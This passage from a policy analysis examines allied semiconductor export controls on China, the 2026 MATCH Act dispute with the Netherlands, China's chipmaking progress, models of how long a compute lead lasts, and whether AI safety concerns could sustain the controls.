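The repeated-game example in the section on cartels shows how this weakens an agreement. The yearly payoffs were 4 for keeping the agreement, 7 for undetected selling and 2 after a collapse, which gave a threshold of 0.6 for the discount factor. Suppose American chip sales reduce the security benefit by 1. The first two payoffs fall to 3 and 6, because a member that cheats still gets the security benefit for a while, and the threshold rises to 0.75. If the sales reduce the benefit by 2, the threshold reaches 1, and the threat of a collapse can no longer keep anyone in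 the agreement. The numbers are invented, but the threshold would rise with other numbers too.

Selling chips to China and withholding chipmaking tools can be seen as two parts of one American plan. The chip sales take customers from Chinese designers such as Huawei, while the tool controls keep Huawei from making enough chips to replace Nvidia's. But the Dutch would then be giving up some of ASML's sales partly to protect Nvidia's. Under CoCom, European officials suspected that export controls protected American computer firms in the same way.

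American sales also weaken the case that Washington made to its allies in 2022 by restricting its own companies first. An ally is more willing to accept a loss if the United States is taking one too, but since August 2025 the American government has wanted a share of the proceeds from those sales instead. Washington's reversals also make the future of the controls less certain. A Dutch minister who keeps refusing licences has to consider that Washington might trade the controls away next year, after ASML has already lost the customers.

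The allies have not loosened their own controls in the eleven months since the H200 decision, and the published Dutch and Japanese rules are still in force. American sales seem to matter more when Washington asks the allies for new controls.

### Pax Silica and the MATCH Act

In December 2025, the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that coordinate their supply chains for chips and AI and try to rely less on Chinese technology. Its members include Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Australia, and the Netherlands joined in June 2026. Members have no binding duty to control exports. The Dutch government hoped that joining would convince Congress that it was a reliable partner and that ASML needed no further restrictions, according to *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026).

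In April 2026, members of both American parties introduced the MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions. The bill would cover more DUV machines than the Dutch controls do, Stanciuc reports. By late June, Dutch ministers were in Washington for the second time in a short period to discuss it, and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, came away mainly irritated, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026).

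In July, members of Congress moved to add the MATCH Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to supply chains, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their chips to make smuggling harder. The AI Overwatch Act is meant to limit the American government's own leniency. Representative Brian Mast introduced the House version after Trump's H200 announcement, and it would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips much as it can with arms. Senator Jim Banks got the Senate version into that chamber's defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

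Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so attaching a measure to it greatly improves the measure's chances. The three measures gained further support in November, as Congress became more eager to restrict chip technology of every kind.

### The Dutch response

The Dutch objected most strongly in the three weeks before the final text of the defence bill appeared. On 26 November, Sjoerdsma told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all, Quell reports. The same day, the lower house called on Congress not to pass the bill "in this form", according to Nieuws.nl's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026).

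Parliament then warned Congress in a letter that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). On 4 December, the prime minister, Rob Jetten, said the cabinet would send its own letter, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026).

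The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, supported the Dutch position, saying allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. Sjoerdsma then cut short a trip to the Gulf to lobby in Washington on 9 and 10 December. "The Netherlands cannot accept this law coming into effect," he said before leaving.

Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Darroch reports that JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% in early December because it expected Chinese demand for the company's less advanced tools to disappear if the bill passed. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue this year, so the bank apparently expects the company to keep some Chinese business or to sell more elsewhere. A 10% loss would still be large for the biggest company in the Netherlands, but losing Chinese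 sales would be much easier to survive in 2028 than in 2024, when China provided over a third of revenue.

The Dutch object both to the loss and to the way Washington wants to impose it. Sjoerdsma's main public argument is that the Netherlands decides its own export policy. The two governments could settle that objection if the Dutch adopted similar rules under their own law, as they did with the 1970i and 1980i in 2024. But the lobbying about ASML's revenue suggests that many Dutch politicians also dislike the restrictions themselves, so an agreed Dutch version would probably be narrower than the American one.

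None of these statements calls for ending the EUV ban or the existing DUV controls. The Dutch in 2026 are refusing to add a new restriction, whereas the British government told Parliament in 1957 that it would stop applying an existing one.

### What the defence bill contains

In early December, it was still unclear whether the final defence bill would include the MATCH Act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last person whose approval the negotiators needed, agreed on 3 December to include all three chip measures. But Senator Ruben Gallego said that the MATCH Act was too broad, needed changes and might have to wait until next year. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) describes rising Dutch hopes of a delay.

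The text of the defense bill, dated 8 December, contains the MATCH Act, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The act has therefore not yet been delayed to 2027, but it isn't law. The House could vote as early as that week, and the bill would then need the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

Chris McGuire, a former White House security official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the negotiators had softened the MATCH Act. It would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can currently buy. How much the change helps ASML depends on which tools those are and on what the final text allows it to service.

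The bill would also ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, give Congress power over sales of advanced chips and require the Commerce Department to license remote access to them. The last provision would address the foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent chips they can't import.

These measures would make the United States a steadier leader, since a president can quickly reverse a Commerce Department rule but needs Congress to change a law. But if the Blackwell ban took effect at the end of December 2026, it would expire in mid-2028. Keeping a lead in AI requires the controls for an estimated two to four years, so the ban would not last even the shortest estimate. The decision would then return to the administration, subject to any review Congress has kept.

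Faisal reports that Nvidia could still sell the H200 to China case by case. Congress would thus be ordering Dutch and Japanese firms to stop selling tools while letting Nvidia sell China a better chip than any China can make in large numbers. The legislation would be much tougher on American firms than the policy of the past year, but it wouldn't restore the bargain of 2022.

### A narrow core or a coalition under pressure

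The more optimistic of two plausible readings of these four years is that the coalition agrees on a narrow core of controls and has kept to it. The EUV ban has held since 2019. The Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023 have outlasted the governments that wrote them, and the Dutch have tightened theirs twice. On this reading, the allies are resisting an addition to the controls, much as EU members fight over each new package of sanctions on Russia while renewing the old ones.

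On the other reading, American pressure has held the coalition together from the start. The Netherlands and Japan were exempted from the American rule of December 2024 because Washington expected them to introduce their own controls, and South Korea's memory firms never had much choice. Such a coalition lasts while the threats are credible and obeying them does allies less harm than resisting. In 2026, Washington demanded more of its allies and began allowing sales of better chips to China, and Dutch opposition spread from one ministry to the cabinet and parliament.

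It would be easier to choose between the readings if Washington had at some point stopped pressing its allies. It came closest in 2025, when the new administration was preoccupied with tariffs and was loosening its own chip controls. The Dutch did not loosen theirs, and their new controls on measuring and inspection tools took effect on schedule. This slightly favours the optimistic reading, but it isn't decisive, because the Dutch also had good reason that year to avoid another quarrel with Washington.

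The two readings probably describe different controls. Dutch governments seem to accept the EUV ban as their own policy, and dropping it would anger the United States for a benefit that Dutch voters have not demanded. The wider DUV and servicing controls look much more like policies that Washington has to keep demanding. If so, the EUV ban is the control most likely to last, but Chinese chipmakers have already partly worked around it.

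The record is too short to give a reliable estimate of the yearly risk that a control will fail. The controls on EUV machines, immersion DUV machines, high-bandwidth memory and AI chips have operated for a combined total of about 16 years, counting each control only until it was substantially loosened. Only the AI chip ban has been, which gives a rate of about 6% a year. With a single case, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 35%, even if the four controls were independent, which they aren't. Counting the brief H20 ban as a separate failure would double the estimate. A yearly risk of 6% would be slightly too high for a two-year strategy meant to have a 90% chance of success, and far too high for a ten-year one.

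This is how the main controls stood on 8 December 2026:

| Item | When restricted, and by whom | Changes since | Still holding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | 2019, by the Netherlands | None of importance | Yes |
| Immersion DUV lithography | September 2023, by the Netherlands for newer models; July 2023, by Japan; October 2023, by the United States for two older models | The Dutch took over the older models in 2024; the MATCH Act would tighten further | In part, since China stocked up and can still buy some machines |
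| Servicing | October 2022, by the United States for American firms and staff | No general Dutch or Japanese ban; the MATCH Act would restrict ASML | For American suppliers, but much less for others |
| High-bandwidth memory | December 2024, by the United States, including Korean products | No general loosening, but each H200 contains such memory | Mostly |
| AI chips | October 2022, by the United States | Tightened in 2023 and April 2025; H20 sales allowed again in July 2025, H200 sales case by case since January 2026 | For Blackwell and newer chips only |

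## How China's substitution and AI progress weaken the controls

Even if no ally loosens its controls, China can weaken them by making its own chips, by smuggling or renting foreign ones, and by using better algorithms that need fewer chips. It is still far behind in making AI chips, but the other two routes make up part of the shortfall.

### Lithography

SMIC makes its best chips on ASML's immersion DUV machines, and until this year no Chinese firm was manufacturing a rival. In July 2026, a state-backed company in Shanghai began manufacturing one, according to The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*. It plans to build about five machines this year and roughly 20 in 2027, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*. That is still far fewer than the roughly 130 that ASML makes (James 2026, *Chinese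 chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). The new machines need more testing and remain far from matching ASML's.

China's domestic lithography machines still depend on foreign parts. Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of domestic immersion DUV lithography machines* reports that some critical parts come from Japan and that local suppliers have caused delays. Stanciuc (2026), citing the Financial Times in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, reports that the best-known Chinese model uses lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The allies could therefore slow Chinese toolmakers by controlling parts as well as whole machines, although some parts are clearly getting through.

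EUV machines are much harder to replicate. A secret laboratory in Shenzhen finished a prototype in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Former ASML engineers built it by copying the company's technology, partly with components from older ASML machines. By December, the prototype could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wants it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. The main difficulty is getting optics as precise as Zeiss's.

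Other experts doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within a decade (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). In October 2026, the Chinese startup Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt light source (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). The first EUV machines used for mass production had about 250 watts. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, told Jo that a Chinese DUV machine drew similar attention a few years ago, and that there is still no word of anyone using it in mass production. Ahn suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless.

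These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because a machine that can print one working chip may be years away from printing thousands of wafers a week at a tolerable cost. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and its customers sold the first chips made with EUV in 2019. China has the advantage of knowing the method works. If it took half as long as ASML did, it would be selling chips made with its own EUV machines in about 2034.

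### Chip factories and yield

Without EUV, SMIC can't pack transistors as tightly as TSMC. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at the equivalent of 5 to 7 nanometres until the end of the decade. Lee (2026) reports in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* that a teardown of a recent Huawei phone chip showed SMIC is still improving density but remains well behind its competitors in energy efficiency.

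Outsiders don't know SMIC's yield, the share of its chips that work, but Huawei's designs offer a clue. If defects are scattered evenly, the yield falls exponentially with the area of the die, the piece of silicon that does the computing:

yield = e^(−*D* × *A*)

Here *D* is the number of defects per square millimetre and *A* is the area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a 70% yield. At the same defect rate, an 800-square-millimetre AI die would have a yield of only 12%.

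Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. For its successor, the Ascend 950, Huawei cut them to about 400. At the defect rate from the phone example, the smaller dies would raise the yield from 18% to 35%, so each wafer would provide about twice as much usable silicon. The 70% in that example is an assumption, and chipmakers can often sell a flawed die by switching off the bad part. But such a large cut in die size suggests that yield is a problem for Huawei.

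SMIC also has too few production lines for its most advanced chips. Fifteen Chinese chip designers are competing for those lines, according to Liang and Li (2026) in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*. SMIC's profit more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, but this is weak evidence of progress in AI chips. Hsiao (2026) argues in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* that Chinese chipmakers have mainly shown this year that they can make money on older types of chip.

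### High-bandwidth memory

Memory is currently the main limit on Huawei's output. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in the last months of 2024, before the American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of these this year. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, of which only about 240,000 will contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory, and the rest will use foreign stacks that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled.

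CXMT, China's largest memory maker, had set aside capacity for about 5,000 wafers a month of high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025, and analysts expect that to reach 100,000 by the end of 2028. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, but only 11 times as much in 2028. The memory control may therefore be most effective for only a couple of years, after the stockpile runs out and before Chinese suppliers can deliver large volumes.

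Analysts disagree about how far Chinese memory lags in quality. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts China one generation behind, with a more advanced product due in 2027, while Epoch AI says two generations. Quantity will probably matter more than quality for the next few years.

### AI chip output

Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The same numbers appear in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), under a deliberately generous scenario in which Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. If Huawei made half as many chips, its 2027 figure would be about 1%. Huawei's share shrinks even as its output doubles because Nvidia is making more chips and each new generation is much more powerful.

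Epoch AI's newer estimate is close to this. Epoch converts every chip into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s and estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million, which puts Huawei at just under 4% of Nvidia's output. Even at the extremes of the uncertainty range, Huawei reaches only 6%. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would stay at about 1% through 2028. Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most about 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

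Optimists about China often measure how much of its own chip demand it can meet, rather than how its computing power compares with America's. Bernstein, an investment research firm, projects that Chinese chips will meet 55% of China's demand in 2027, up from 17% in 2023, and that Chinese capacity will exceed demand by 2028, Forkast reports. Both this and Epoch AI's forecast could come true. Chinese firms could buy all their AI chips at home and still have a small fraction of America's computing power, because demand depends on how much they can afford to spend. Bernstein's forecast is therefore more useful for judging Nvidia's prospects in China than for predicting who will train the best models.

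Huawei's technical work gives better reasons for optimism. The company says its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*). Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking thousands of them into one system. It also plans to stack two layers of circuits, which would greatly increase density without EUV, and export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers. But the first Ascend with stacked circuits is due in 2030, and Nvidia is expected to stack more advanced circuits in 2028.

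Forecasts of this kind can change quickly. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that the gap between the best Chinese and Western chips had narrowed from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold. By a somewhat different measure, the gap is now about sevenfold, and Epoch AI expects it to reach 17.5-fold next year.

| Item | China's position in 2026 | Sceptical forecast | Bullish forecast |
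|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV machines | About five, with some foreign parts | Far from matching ASML | Roughly 20 in 2027 |
| EUV machines | A prototype that makes light but no chips | No viable machine within a decade | Working chips in 2028–2030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Enough for about 240,000 Ascend chips | Two generations behind | One generation behind, next product in 2027 |
| AI chips | Just under 4% of Nvidia's computing power | About 1% through 2028 with Chinese memory alone | Enough for China's own demand by 2028 |

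Chinese production therefore seems unlikely to defeat the controls within the two to four years they must last to keep a lead, but it is much more likely to do so over ten years or more.

### Computing power from other sources

Chinese labs have more computing power than Chinese factories can supply. Some of it comes from goods China acquired before a control took effect or despite it, such as the chipmaking tools its firms stockpiled in 2023 and 2024. TSMC also made nearly three million Ascend dies in those two years, in breach of American rules, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. That is enough for almost 1.5 million two-die chips.

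Smuggling adds a lot more. David Feith, a former White House official, told the Senate that smugglers had brought an estimated 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*). The middle estimate of 660,000 is equal to about a third of China's AI computing power and three-quarters of what Huawei will produce this year. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

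Chinese companies can also rent chips they aren't allowed to import. Anthropic cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models in data centres in Southeast Asia. According to Feith, a gap in American rules apparently also let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips for months, until the Commerce Department said in May 2026 that these sales need a licence. Neither source estimates how much computing power Chinese firms get from abroad, so China's real total could be well above the figures for domestic and smuggled chips. Legal sales could add even more. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s, which the United States now licenses case by case, would give China more computing power in a year than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029.

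Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, also reduces the value of a lead in chips, because the copying lab gets some of the benefit of computing power that its rival paid for. The copying lab still needs chips to train and run its own model, and copying alone is unlikely to put it ahead. It is hard to say how many months distillation saves Chinese labs. Anthropic calls it important, but Anthropic is one of the companies they copy. The governments of chip-supplying countries can do little about distillation, because only text crosses the border.

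### Turning a compute gap into a lead in time

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why denying a country chips can't keep a capability from it forever. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware reduce the cost of reaching a given level of capability, so more developers can reach it (the "access effect"). The same improvements also let the biggest spenders reach higher levels (the "performance effect"). So a country with more chips can stay ahead, but its rivals will be able to match each advance some time later.

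The delay depends on how fast AI developers' effective compute grows. Effective compute is the computing power they use multiplied by the efficiency of their algorithms. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. CNAS cites an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed capability halves about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency a year. At these rates, effective compute grows about 12-fold a year.

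Suppose that the leader has *R* times as much effective compute as the follower and that both grow *g*-fold a year. After *L* years, the follower has *g*ᴸ times what it has now, so it reaches the leader's present level when *g*ᴸ = *R*. The lead in years is therefore

*L* = ln *R* / ln *g*

Anthropic cites a study which estimates that the United States will have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightens its controls. With *R* = 11 and *g* = 12, the lead is 2.40/2.48 = 0.97 years, or just under 12 months. The table gives the lead for other values, in months:

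| Leader's advantage | 2.8-fold growth a year | 12-fold | 144-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 13 | 5 | 3 |
| 11 times | 28 | 12 | 6 |
| 25 times | 37 | 16 | 8 |
| 100 times | 53 | 22 | 11 |

The 2.8-fold column also applies if China never gets another chip but keeps up with better algorithms. If the United States has 11 times as much compute as China, China would still reach today's American level in a little over two years.

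Because the lead depends on the logarithm of the American advantage in computing power, large changes in the supply of chips have fairly small effects on it. If China lost all its smuggled chips, about a third of its total, the American advantage would grow by half, which at 12-fold annual growth adds only two months to the lead. If China doubled its computing power, the lead would shrink by a little over three months. Anthropic's target of a 12 to 24 month lead would require an advantage of 12 to 144 times, so the 11-fold advantage it hopes to get from tighter controls falls slightly short of even the lower end.

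Faster progress shortens the lead even if the ratio stays the same. If AI advanced twice as fast, two years of growth would fit into one, *g* would be 12² = 144, and the lead from an 11-fold advantage would fall to about six months. The gap in ability would be the same, but it would take half as long to cross. This makes no difference for some purposes, such as finding software flaws, where the leader has the better model whether the rival is six months behind or twelve. But negotiating a treaty or repairing a power grid would take about as long as before, and a six-month lead leaves much less time for it.

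The formula assumes that both sides have equally good algorithms and devote the same share of their chips to their best model. China could instead concentrate its chips in a single lab, as CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* expects. If its best lab had three times as large a share of the national total as the best American lab, an 11-fold American advantage in total chips would shrink to less than fourfold between the two labs, and the lead would shrink to about six months. CSIS thinks this will stop working once a single model needs millions of chips, because China won't have enough even if it pools them all.

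### Whether a compute advantage compounds

Anthropic responds to the efficiency argument by saying that finding better algorithms also takes computing power, especially once AI systems do the research. The side with fewer chips would then improve its algorithms more slowly than the other.

If American effective compute grew 12-fold a year and Chinese only sixfold, an 11-fold American advantage would become 44-fold after two years. China would then be where the United States had been about 18 months earlier, a lead in the middle of Anthropic's target range. Unless the United States started with a larger advantage in chips, a lead that long would require China's growth rate to be only half of America's. If China's effective compute instead grew tenfold a year, the lead after two years would be about 13 months.

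For its lead to compound, the leader also has to keep its discoveries to itself. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that labs short of chips adapt, citing DeepSeek, which released a competitive model for far less money than its American rivals. DeepSeek has repeatedly said that computing power is its biggest constraint, so its success doesn't show that chips no longer matter. But if Chinese labs can learn new methods within months from published papers, former employees or the models themselves, their algorithms will improve almost as fast as American ones and the gap will compound slowly.

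Much of this depends on secrecy at a few American companies. If AI-run research produces most of the important ideas and those companies keep them secret, computing power could matter much more than the simple formula implies. If the ideas leak, faster research will mainly shorten the lead.

### Whether controls speed up self-sufficiency

ASML claims that the controls speed up Chinese toolmaking. Its former chief executive, Peter Wennink, had already warned that they would force China to develop the most advanced chipmaking technology on its own, according to Techzine's *How close is China's EUV project to eliminating ASML's monopoly?*. Supporters of the controls reply that China was already trying to do so. Anthropic points out that China's industrial plan, Made in China 2025, and its national chip fund began years before the controls. Feith points out that China came to dominate solar power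 and batteries without comparable controls to spur it on.

*China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Allen, 2025) gives the best account of the evidence, and it supports both sides to some extent. When the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in April 2018, the move shocked China's leaders into promoting domestic chips much more aggressively. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC started a campaign to replace its American suppliers, with more than 800 people working on it full time. No significant American export control applied to YMTC at that point, so the fear of controls was enough to prompt the campaign.

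But China needs more than motivation to become self-sufficient. Allen explains that foreign toolmakers used to help Chinese customers plan factories, solve production problems and sometimes develop new processes, and that the controls stopped much of this help for advanced chips. Chinese toolmakers also lost legal access to American parts. A 2024 Bernstein study found that China's progress in each part of the chip industry depended mostly on how complex the technology was, and much less on how strict the controls were.

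China's programme came before the controls, but this only partly answers ASML because controls can speed up an existing programme. They probably did so with EUV. SMIC reportedly ordered a machine from ASML in April 2018, and Washington began pressing the Dutch to block such sales that year. China began its drive to recruit foreign chip engineers in 2019. If ASML had delivered the machine, China would have had less reason to spend so much on copying it.

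Without the ban, Chinese chipmakers could have bought EUV machines from the start. Suppose the ban led China to develop its own in 2034 instead of 2044. Its chipmakers would still have gone without EUV for about 15 years. For a strategy that needs a lead in the next few years, that delay matters far more than China developing its own machines sooner.

A threatened control can be worse than either a firm ban or open trade, because it gives Chinese firms a reason to replace foreign tools while they can still buy and study them. The MATCH Act is now such a threat. Tom's Hardware notes that all three companies reportedly due to receive the first Chinese DUV machines are among the firms the act would cut off from ASML.

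Relaxing the controls now probably wouldn't undo the acceleration. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year, up from $7.5 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*), and it can spend some of that on making better chips. Chinese industry observers say the shift to domestic chips is irreversible whatever Washington does, according to a state newspaper article, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). The observers have an obvious reason to say so, but Allen, who supports the controls, also thinks no American policy could persuade China to give up its goal.

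The acceleration does the most harm to strategies that depend on withholding chips much later. Once China can make good chips in quantity, the allies can no longer threaten to cut it off, and Chinese firms can supply countries that the allies refuse to supply. A government that uses its chokepoint to gain a few years in the 2020s may therefore lack that leverage when it wants to enforce a treaty in the 2040s.

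## Whether AI safety can give allies a lasting reason to keep the controls

The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea restrict chip technology mostly because they worry about China or want to stay on good terms with Washington. Both reasons could fade. CoCom, the Western bloc's Cold War export control group, closed a little over two years after the Soviet Union dissolved. Advanced AI could stay dangerous however well the allies get on with Beijing, so safety might be a more durable reason to keep the controls. For now, allied governments hardly mention AI safety when they explain their export rules.

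### The reasons governments give

The American explanations are the most detailed. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Commerce Department said China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its citizens. AI was one of several tools for this. The department gave AI models more weight in the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), arguing that China wanted to train them to help it surpass American and allied forces. In both years, the department worried mainly about what the Chinese state would do with AI that worked as intended.

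In January 2025, the short-lived AI Diffusion Rule added catastrophic misuse by others to the official reasons for the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warned that a model trained on biological or chemical data could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction. A White House fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also mentioned such weapons and powerful cyberattacks. The rule's opening list of dangers doesn't include loss of control, in which AI systems act against the intentions of the people running them.

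Dutch ministers have said much less. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), the trade minister cited "national security grounds". Her letter to parliament that March had set three goals, according to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*: keeping Dutch goods out of foreign weapons, avoiding long-term strategic dependence, and maintaining Dutch technological leadership. The last goal can also be a reason to oppose controls, because ASML funds its research from its sales.

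Her successor, Reinette Klever, referred to advanced military applications in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (Government of the Netherlands, 2024), which doesn't mention AI. When Klever extended the controls again, in *Klever* (Government of the Netherlands, 2025), she spoke of keeping "control over who gains possession of what technology".

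Japan based its controls on a law for maintaining peace and security in Japan and abroad. Its trade minister denied having any particular country in mind, CSIS reports. South Korea has had less to explain, because its memory makers follow an American rule and the country has no comparable rule of its own. The nearest thing to a Korean justification is the Pax Silica declaration of December 2025, which Japan and South Korea were among the first seven countries to sign. It had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026).

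The declaration accompanying the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) is about supply chains, investment and unfair trade. It calls "trustworthy systems" essential to security but doesn't say what an untrustworthy system might do.

| Who and when | Stated reasons | Dangers from AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022–23 | Chinese military power, weapons of mass destruction, surveillance | AI as a tool of the Chinese state |
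| United States, January 2025 | The same, plus misuse by others | Catastrophic misuse, in a rule withdrawn after four months |
| Netherlands, 2023–25 | National security, military use, strategic dependence, technological leadership | None specified |
| Japan, 2023 | Peace and security | None specified |
| South Korea and other Pax Silica members, since December 2025 | Supply chains and economic security | None specified |

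Governments tend to cite whatever reasons their export laws recognise, and they may have others they don't state. But European law, at least, allows a safety rationale. CSIS explains that an EU member can add its own controls for "public security, including the prevention of acts of terrorism". A model that could help a terrorist make a virus would easily fit that wording, though the risk of losing control of an AI system might require a broader reading.

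### How safety could hold the suppliers together

An AI disaster in China could harm people in the Netherlands. An engineered virus would spread across borders, and so could a swarm of AI agents that nobody could shut down. This risk would give the Dutch their own reason to keep chips from careless developers, whatever they thought of American power or the future of Taiwan.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a safety agreement that would also benefit its members. They would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep chips and cloud computing from states that refused to join. The benefits would compensate members for the cost of regulation, and the export controls would stop outsiders from undercutting them. A member that broke the rules could lose its own access to advanced chips.

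The benefits might be cheap access to AI models, reserved computing capacity or cash. O'Keefe warns that a state could collect chips or model weights and then leave, so services that the other members can switch off are safer to offer. He also wants procedures to restrain the "unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". The Dutch government would presumably welcome them after this year's dispute over the MATCH Act.

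The plan does less for the Netherlands in other ways. O'Keefe designed the benefits mainly for poorer countries and expects the countries that gain most from AI to pay for them. The Netherlands has gained a great deal from the AI boom through ASML, so it would more likely pay for the benefits than receive them. Compensating for ASML's lost sales would require adding a separate payment to the plan.

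Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a more self-interested motive for the suppliers. He thinks they currently take part in the controls because they worry about China and value their alliance with the United States, but he expects them to have another reason once they regulate frontier AI themselves. A country with plenty of chips and no rules could attract developers, much as a tax haven attracts companies, and build unsafe systems. Belfield argues that regulated states wouldn't tolerate such a "compute haven", let alone supply it with chips.

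Whether AI safety can give allies a lasting reason to keep the controls depends on the supplier countries having strict AI rules to protect, and their progress has been uneven. The EU's obligations for developers of the largest models took effect in August 2025, and South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026. Japan's 2025 law relies mostly on voluntary cooperation. The American executive order that Belfield treated as part of the emerging system is no longer in force, and Congress hasn't passed a law to replace it.

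Governments have also shown some tolerance for possible havens. Belfield named the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip importers without effective regulation of frontier AI. In November 2025, the United States approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to a company in each country. The Emirates is now a member of Pax Silica, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). Washington wanted assurances that the chips wouldn't reach China but didn't require the kind of safety regime Belfield describes for the sales to go ahead.

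The history of tax havens isn't very reassuring either, since companies went on using them for decades while governments complained. Unlike tax authorities, chip suppliers can withhold something a haven needs. But the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have few frontier developers that a haven could undercut, so their main reason to withhold it would have to be fear of an accident or an attack.

### Whether allies see the danger

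Allied governments have acknowledged these dangers, though mostly outside trade policy. In November 2023, the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from advanced AI, whether deliberate or unintentional. The EU's code of practice for the largest models, published in July 2025, asks developers to assess the risk of losing control of their models. Officials in digital ministries usually write such texts, while trade and foreign ministries decide on export licences, so safety policy and export policy may simply have developed separately.

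The summits have led to few commitments. Belfield recounts that governments meeting in Seoul in May 2024 planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, in time for a summit in France. The declaration from that summit, held in Paris in February 2025, contained no such thresholds, and the United States and Britain didn't sign it. Vice President JD Vance said there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

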